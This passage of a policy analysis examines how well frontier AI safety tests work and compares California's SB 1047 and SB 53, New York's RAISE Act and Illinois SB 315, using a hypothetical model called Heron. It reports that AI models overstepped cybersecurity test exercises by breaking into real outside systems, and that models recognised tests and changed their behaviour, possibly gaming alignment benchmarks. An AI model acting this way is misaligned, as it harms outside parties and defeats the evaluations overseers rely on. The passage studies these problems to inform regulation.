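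These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, since the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble. Requiring a model to be right sixteen times in a row also lowers any score. The pattern of the failures is more informative. About half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The other half came from questions that it got wrong only sometimes, and a single run can easily miss those failures. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three together produced 11 in 324. A tester who happened to leave out the difficult variant would have measured a failure rate of 3% instead of 21%.

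Tests for a dangerous capability should usually measure the chance that a model succeeds at least once, because an attacker who can recognise a good answer will keep trying until one comes. A model that solves a step in making a weapon on only 10% of tries would have an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty tries, if the tries were independent. Safeguards have to work every time, and small failure rates add up over many attacks. Heron's improved safeguards let through 0.5% of attacks, so on the same assumption they would have only a 37% chance of blocking 200 in a row. If a law bases its pass marks on single-try averages, it will understate both dangers.

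### Where the errors come from

When testers find a dangerous capability in a model, they have shown that it exists, but they may miss one that better methods or more time would have revealed. Weak effort therefore mostly produces false passes, even when everyone involved is honest.

Testing a model at only one setting can miss much of what it can do. Kelly and colleagues varied reasoning effort, which is how much working a model does before it answers. On the strictest measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. More effort raised GPT-6 Astra's overall score by 2.5 points and that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by at least 18. Because the gains vary so much, a regulator can't correct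 for weak testing by adding a standard allowance to every result.

Results also vary from run to run and with the tools the model has. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If every run had the same 21% chance of going wrong, a tester would have missed the behaviour 79% of the time with one run and 31% of the time with five.

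AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for the exercise. Without it, the model could not have reached anyone outside, and the same runs might have shown no problem. AISI no longer enables access as standard, which makes its tests safer to run but less like the conditions in which customers use the model.

Someone also has to notice the failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The company found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar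 severity.

A pass applies only to the system the testers examined. The developer may later train the model further, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards. A model's name can also come to refer to a different model. Before Kelly and colleagues began their evaluation, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash had started going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A law therefore has to tie the result to a particular version.

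Safeguards can also stop working without anyone deciding to change them. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter. The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. If a regulator had passed the model because of that filter, the result could have been wrong for most of a year.

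Retesting after every change would be expensive, so a law may let a pass carry over to similar models. Anthropic took this approach in a 2025 assessment. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. A statute that allowed this would have to specify how much further training, or how large a gain in capability, puts a model outside the scope.

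### Models that recognise a test

A behaviour test assumes that a model will act the same way in use as it does in the test. This assumption can fail if the model can tell the two apart. Similarly, if a driver slows down for a speed camera, the camera's reading is accurate but misleading about how fast he drives on the rest of the road.

In 2025, Anthropic withheld results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent how the model would behave in similar real situations. The company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), says the model showed many clear signs of recognising all three of the extreme scenarios in the set as tests. Anthropic expected that it often recognised them without saying so.

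Reports from 2026 describe the same difficulty in stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found signs that the model sometimes noticed it was being graded and adjusted its behaviour, which could make it harder to predict how it would act in real use. Fable 5.2's audit scores, discussed above, raise the same doubt.

Experts can disagree about what a good score means. After the hacking exercise, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A legal test would record a pass in either case, though the pass is probably right if training is the cause and may be false if the models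 recognized the test.

More trials don't solve this, because the 3/*n* bound accounts only for chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but in only 0.01% of tests. It would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. If it did, the testers would report an upper bound of 0.3%, which would be correct for behaviour in tests but less than a third of the true rate in use.

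Models also sometimes mistake a real system for a simulation. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that has seen many simulations may make this mistake, so evaluators can't simply dismiss misconduct in an obvious simulation as harmless.

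Recognition of the test causes less trouble for tests of capability, since a model can't demonstrate a capability it lacks. It might still perform below its ability, so a low score remains open to doubt. For behaviour tests, a legislator could require testers to measure signs of recognition and report the result as inconclusive when those signs are common. Under an approval regime, an inconclusive result would keep the model off the market, so developers would have a reason to help build more realistic tests.

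### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR reviewed how much assurance the evidence from a leading company, Anthropic, gives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considered whether its models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The report argued that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment was very unlikely. It cited the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it had trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. The report listed several limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

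On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. In a later system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk as low and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Part of the evidence for the change came from an accidental internet connection.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, though this was a best guess. They based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version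 made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during the company's review.

METR therefore accepted the verdict but doubted the test. This matters for a prohibition because a pass from a less reliable test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. In the example of 1,000 models, the test catches 80% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.2%. If the test caught only 20%, and still wrongly failed 10% of safe models, a pass would lower the chance only to 4.5%, though the certificate would look the same. METR's reassurance also rests mainly on what the model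 is unable to do, an argument that weakens as models improve.

Extensive access to a developer's data may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a law had tied a ban to that threshold, the same evidence could have supported either a release or a prohibition.

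### When an imperfect test justifies a ban

Defenders of prohibitions can reply that a test may be wrong quite often and still be useful. In the original example, a model that fails is about 25 times as likely to be dangerous as one that passes. Blocking every model that fails would keep 40 of the 50 dangerous models off the market, while ignoring the test because of its errors would allow all 50 to be released.

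A ban tied to a failed test is justified only if the result should change the decision. Among the models that fail, there are 95 safe ones for every 40 dangerous ones, or about 2.4 to 1, so blocking them is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 2.4 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Below that figure, regulators should allow every model. Among the models that pass, the ratio is 855 to 10, so if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 86 times as much harm, regulators should block those too. The test is therefore useful only when the harm ratio is between about 2.4 and 86.

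A weaker test is useful over a narrower range. If it catches only 20% of dangerous models, the range runs from 9.5 to 21. If it fails dangerous and safe models at the same rate, the range disappears, and the ban would do no better than blocking the same number of models at random.

Regulators can also require a second test before blocking a model that fails the first. Suppose the 135 models that failed take a second test, which catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 20% of the safe ones. Regulators would then block 36 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about 65% of the blocked models would be dangerous, up from 30%. However, four more dangerous models would pass. This approach works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A second set of questions from the same testers, using the same methods, may well repeat the first test's errors.

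These calculations need rough error rates, and for some dangers nobody has them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. She worries that people talk about auditing and verification as if the science were further along than it is. This is a strong objection to a law that treats a good alignment score as permission to release a model, but a weaker one to a ban triggered by a demonstrated ability to help novices make a pathogen, because testers can measure that ability with a control group and repeat the experiment.

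A failed test also justifies a ban more strongly than a passed test justifies reassurance. Testers who draw out a dangerous capability and defeat the safeguards have shown a route to harm that a user could follow and other testers can check. A pass may only mean that the testers stopped looking too soon. A law can account for this by blocking a model after a confirmed fail and letting regulators reopen a pass whenever new evidence appears.

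## State bans and the disclosure laws that followed

California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bills that would have forbidden companies to release dangerous frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, and New York replaced its ban a few months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. Those two states and Illinois now have disclosure laws, which require large developers to explain how they test their models but do not require any particular test result.

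### What SB 1047 would have prohibited

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and to models made by giving one of these substantial further training at a cost above $10 million. If there was an "unreasonable risk" that such a model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the developer could not release it, and could use it internally only to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. If Heron had posed an unreasonable risk, Calder's engineers would have had to stop using it for their everyday work.

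Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

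Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down. The protocol had to describe how to test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

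Calder and the government laboratory had disagreed about whether to test Heron with its safeguards on. SB 1047 would have made the results with and without safeguards relevant. The bill would have required the testing procedure to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", but it would also have required the protocol to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Calder could have cited the gain of three percentage points with refusals switched on, but would also have had to address the gain of 14 points without them.

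Under the bill, the developer would then have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, without needing an official's approval before release. Within 30 days after the developer first released the model or put it to ordinary use, a senior officer would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement that included the assessment's outcome. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance, but not individual models.

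If the Attorney General disagreed with the developer's judgment, a court would have decided, and it could have ordered the developer to withdraw the model even if no one had been hurt. The main fine would have applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. It could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one.

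### What makes a risk unreasonable

The bill did not define "unreasonable risk" either. The phrase is familiar from negligence law, where courts often weigh the probability and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing Heron adds a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 deaths a year, or $1 million if a court values a life at $10 million. A filter that costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected loss by $500,000 a year, so leaving it out would be unreasonable. But if withholding Heron would cost Calder and its customers $50 million a year, Calder would not have to withhold it under the same calculation. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, and Calder ought to withhold the model.

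The standard can therefore require a cheap safeguard at one level of risk and a ban at another, without new legislation. But what it requires depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. In the earlier estimate for Heron, plausible inputs gave probabilities from about 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 4.

Under SB 1047, courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. That comparison would have been of limited value if practice was weak across the industry. Stelling and colleagues later gave companies' safety frameworks a median score of 18%, which suggests it was. From 2027, a state agency would also have had to issue yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable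 risks, so the standard could have become more precise over time.

Critics often overstated what the bill required. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, they commonly claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which its text said did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators nevertheless replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" in the final amendments.

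### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's coverage. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The message did not discuss the release ban.

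Newsom's point about small models looks stronger now than it did in 2024, given Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but it fixed the $100 million cost threshold in statute, adjusted only for inflation, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. This is a reason to cover more models while still covering the large ones. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. One could defend treating the two bills differently on the ground that people are more likely to assume a model is safe when the law bans unsafe ones.

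His argument about high-risk settings is weaker. It applies to systems that screen job applicants or control power stations, where the danger depends on how the customer uses them, but someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot.

The bill's supporters replied that the state had lost a chance to act in time. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said the veto "forfeits our country's most promising opportunity to implement responsible guardrails". The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already argued for acting early. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as saying that society had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then "wringing our hands".

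Newsom had conceded that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and might well need to act without Congress. On the day of the veto, he also announced that leading researchers would advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The legislature later cited their report in the findings of SB 53. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, as did Encode, which had backed the earlier bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

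### New York's ban and its repeal

New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined deployment to include the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

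Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. When a person used the model to cause the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

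The bill used the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, but it would also have covered distilled models whose training computation cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Covering these models partly addressed Newsom's objection about small models.

Like California's SB 1047, the bill required the developer to write a safety protocol, test the model, keep records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and decide whether the risk was unreasonable. The Attorney General could seek a court order against the release, or a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Unlike SB 1047, the bill allowed a fine even without actual harm or an imminent threat.

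Because the ban concerned the risk that deployment "would create", a company could have argued that its release created little new risk when rivals already sold equally capable models. If a court had accepted this argument, the baseline for judging new risk could have risen with each release. The bill had no equivalent of California's yearly guidance, so companies would have learned what "unreasonable" meant mostly from lawsuits.

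Hochul raised a similar problem when she signed the act in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that legislators had agreed to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that during negotiations she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's law. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

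The amending act, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, removed the ban when Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It replaces the 2025 text with one that has no rule against releasing a model because of the risk it poses. Some descriptions of the law still include the ban. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, for example, accurately describes the 2025 text but not the one companies will have to follow. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) identifies the amended text as the final version.

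The identical New York Assembly bill, *A. 9449*, moved the law's start date to 1 January 2027. Hochul had signed the original on 19 December, and it was due to take effect 90 days later. She signed the amendments about a week after it was due to take effect, so the ban may technically have been in force for a few days in March 2026.

The new text prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the supervising office's costs. This prohibition is unrelated to testing. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office may write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, but it would probably exceed its powers if it used these to bring back the earlier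 ban.

### What California requires instead

SB 53 imposes five kinds of duty, which take effect at different points in a model's life cycle.

A large developer must first write and publish a safety framework. AGORA's copy of the law lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses a threshold, and how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The company sets its own thresholds, but it must follow its framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

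Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, listing basic facts such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Developers may publish the report at the same time as they release the model, so officials and the public have no guaranteed time to react to a bad result before release.

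After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test that the developer designed to provoke it does not count.

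The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 1047 would have protected a wider group, including all of a developer's employees.

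Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this rule, violates its own framework, or fails to publish or report what the law requires faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers or court orders to stop a release.

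### New York and Illinois

New York's amended law copies most of this structure. So does Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the enacted law is titled, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as an emerging common model for the states, though Congress could still override it.

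| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
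| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with a bad result | None | None | None |

The Illinois audit is the largest addition, but the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Illinois also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This should make results easier to compare across companies, but the comparison may not mean much because no law requires them to run the same tests.

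### Heron under both Californian laws

Suppose the computation for Heron cost $150 million and Calder had revenue of $800 million last year, so both SB 1047 and SB 53 apply. Heron raises novices' success on the biology problems by 14 points when its safeguards are off. With the refusals switched on, expert attackers still get useful answers to 4% of dangerous questions.

Under SB 1047, Calder would probably have to conclude that Heron is reasonably capable of enabling a critical harm. The ban applied only to unreasonable risks, so Calder could still sell the model if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It would have to report its risk assessment to the Attorney General within 30 days of releasing Heron. The Attorney General could then ask a court to stop the release. If the court also found an imminent threat to public safety, Calder could be fined up to $15 million for a first violation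 and $45 million for a later one.

Under SB 53, Calder would consult its own framework. If the framework promises "appropriate" safeguards for any model that raises novices' success by more than ten points, Calder could describe the refusals, publish a summary of the result and release Heron on the same day. It would risk a penalty only if it had promised something more precise, such as blocking 99% of attacks, or if it misrepresented the result. Even then, the $1 million penalty would be about an eighth of one per cent of its revenue.

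| What Calder does | Under SB 1047 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the filter, so that 0.5% of attacks succeed, and sells access | Probably lawful | Lawful if it publishes the required summary |
| Sells access while 4% of attacks succeed | Uncertain until a court decides | Lawful unless its framework promised better |
| Publishes the weights | Probably unlawful, since users can remove the safeguards | Lawful unless its framework ruled it out |
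| Tells the public that the tests found no danger | Unlawful if it misrepresents its safety protocol | Unlawful, with a penalty of up to $1 million |

SB 1047 would have held Calder accountable for its judgement and given the state a way to stop Heron's release if a court disagreed, but it would not necessarily have kept Heron off the market. The laws differ most on open weights, though a court order against publication would have been useful only if it came before people copied the weights.

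### The case for disclosure

Disclosure laws avoid the hardest part of designing a ban, which is agreeing on a pass mark. California does not have to decide whether a ten-point gain is too large, or how to weigh the harm of a false pass against the harm of a false fail. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a ban held back 95 safe ones to stop 40 dangerous ones, while a disclosure law would not hold back any of the safe ones. If a test later turns out to be poor, the company has published a misleading number, but the public has not lost a useful product.

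Disclosure can also produce the evidence legislators would need to set a sensible pass mark. According to SB 53's findings, many companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. With several years of results and incidents, legislators could see which tests predicted real problems. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, so officials will have to consider whether the law still covers the right models.

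Some of what Anthropic published in 2026 supports this argument, including its admission of the gap in its classifier and the risk report that METR publicly criticised. However, SB 53 deserves only limited credit for these disclosures, since Anthropic was already publishing system cards and letting METR review its risk reports in 2025, before the law took effect. A better test would be whether companies that used to publish little now publish more.

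### The case against disclosure

The most obvious objection to disclosure laws is that a company may publish a bad result and release the model anyway. Disclosure works best when people can use the information to protect themselves, as when a shopper with an allergy reads a label and buys something else. If somebody made a pathogen with Heron's help, most of the victims would not be Calder's customers, and a published test summary would give them no way to avoid the harm. Customers might even prefer the more dangerous model if it was better at biology.

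When Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", SB 53 did not require it to delay the two new models whose system card reported the change. The company may well have been right to go ahead, since METR also judged the risk low as of July. But the law would not have required a delay for a much more alarming rating either, unless the company's framework committed it to stop.

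Disclosure also depends on what the company chooses to test and publish. A developer that runs fewer tests has fewer bad results to report, and its public summary can leave out the details that matter most. For example, METR based its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring on material that readers of the public risk report could not see.

The official record is too short to show whether regulators learn more. As of early December 2026, the main duties have begun under only one of the three laws, California's. The first public reports on incidents are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. California's will contain only anonymised totals. New York's and Illinois' must also include anything the responsible office or agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with any changes it recommends to the law. The incident reports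 behind all three are exempt from public records laws. Enforcement is also hard to assess while it remains unclear what counts as breaking a framework. The bans can't be used for comparison, because SB 1047 never took effect and New York repealed its ban before the rest of the act began.

SB 53's definition of an incident may also exclude much of the evidence that legislators need. As far as is known, nobody was injured when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, so the law would probably not have required a report unless a model had deceived Anthropic to get around its controls. SB 1047 had a wider definition. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acting without a user's request, or the failure of a technical control, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's 2025 text was similar. Both bills also required companies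 to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, whereas SB 53 requires only summaries. By dropping their bans in favor of narrower laws, the two states lost some of the disclosure that might have shown whether a ban was necessary.

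## Approval before release

SB 53 leaves Calder free to release Heron despite a bad test result, and an approval regime would take away that freedom. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that the government, not companies, should set them. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluation of models before any deployment, internal or external. Licensing is the strictest way to meet these demands.

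### From application to decision

Suppose Calder's country adopts an approval regime with the limits from the earlier example. Novices may gain no more than ten percentage points from the model without safeguards, unless its safeguards limit expert attackers to a 1% success rate.

Calder first applies for a permit, stating the exact version of Heron, how it plans to release the model, and who will have access. These details matter because a permit to sell Heron as a service would not cover publishing its weights.

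Calder submits evidence with its application, including the results of its own tests, records of attempts to break the safeguards, and perhaps a safety case. The regulator first checks that the file is complete. If the law sets a deadline for the decision, the time allowed usually starts running only after this check, which gives an overworked regulator a reason to find something missing.

The regulator, or a private body working for it, then repeats the most important tests and adds some that Calder has not seen. The testers need access to both the version of Heron that customers would use and a version with refusals switched off.

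The regulator can attach conditions to an approval. It refuses Heron at first because expert attackers succeed too often, then approves it with conditions once Calder has added its filter. Calder must keep the filter running, sell access only as a service, and report any new attack that raises the attackers' success rate above 1%. The conditions matter because Heron is acceptable only while the filter is on, and the regulator can suspend the permit if Calder breaks them.

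If the regulator had refused again, Calder could have appealed, first to the agency and then to a court. American courts mostly review whether an agency followed the law and had reasonable grounds, and they don't usually decide for themselves whether a product is safe. A company that wins often gets only a fresh decision from the same agency. Heron would stay off the market during the appeal, and a win after a year would be worth little if the model was out of date by then.

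Finally, Calder will want to change Heron. Calder will put off repairs to its safeguards if every change needs a new application, but if none does, the permit will soon describe an outdated version of Heron. A workable law might let Calder strengthen its filter and tell the regulator afterwards, but require a new application for substantial further training, powerful new tools, or publication of the weights.

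### What the developer has to prove

An approval regime puts the burden of proof on the developer. How much this matters depends on how precise the test is.

If a test has a margin of error of six points either way, Calder can win approval only by showing that the gain is below the ten-point limit even at the top of the margin, so it needs a measured gain below four. If the government instead had to justify a blocking order, it would have to show that the gain was above ten even at the bottom of the margin, so it would need a measured gain above 16. If the measured gain is between four and 16, whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

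With four times as many volunteers, the margin falls to three points and the disputed range shrinks to between seven and 13. A model with a measured gain of six would not win approval after the small trial but would after the large one, if the measured gain stayed the same, so its developer has a reason to pay for better evidence. Under a blocking order, developers have the opposite incentive. Heron's measured gain of 14 would not justify an order after the small trial but would after the large one, so Calder would do best to keep its trial small.

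The statute also has to say how much proof is enough, because a regulator that demanded certainty could refuse every model.

### When the regulator is slow

Because developers must wait for the regulator's answer before releasing a model, legislators may set a deadline after which they can release it anyway. OpenAI took this approach in a blueprint for federal rules that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate each model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, under the blueprint, CAISI could not block a release and developers could ship if it missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to meet the deadline.

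A simple queue model shows how quickly that can become a problem. Suppose an agency reviews applications one at a time and can finish *m* = 12 a year. If *a* applications arrive each year, at random times and with randomly varying difficulty, the average time from application to decision is 1/(*m* − *a*) years.

| Applications a year | Average time to a decision | Share that take more than three months |
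|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 22% |
| 9 | 4 months | 47% |
| 11 | 12 months | 78% |

In all three rows, each review takes an average of one month of work, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. The agency can in principle keep up with 11 applications a year, but applicants wait an average of a year for a decision. If the law lets developers release after three months without a decision, 78% of the models reach the public before the agency has finished reviewing them. A shortage of staff therefore causes long delays when developers must wait for approval, and makes the review a formality when they don't have to. If the agency could work twice as fast, the average time with 11 applications would fall from a year to about four weeks.

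### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A 2023 outline from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal set out a licensing proposal by Blumenthal and Sen. Hawley. An independent oversight body would have registered companies developing models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

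The two senators' 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is more modest. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that better algorithms might make obsolete, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

The Department of Energy would do the testing, much of it classified, with independent assessors where feasible. According to the U.S. Senate text, the tests should measure how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, scheming against the people who run the system, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and threats to critical infrastructure. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets, though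 such erosion seems hard to measure in a laboratory before release.

The bill bars release only if a developer doesn't take part in testing or withholds materials. It sets no pass mark, so a developer may release a system that fails a test or lacks approval. The fine of at least $1 million a day applies even to a developer who refuses to take part but releases nothing.

The text doesn't require the tests to finish before release, and it sets no deadline for them. A company that had joined the programme and handed over everything requested could probably release its system while the testers were still working, unless the department defined participation more strictly. Slow testing then wouldn't delay the release, but the department's report might arrive after millions of people had started using the system.

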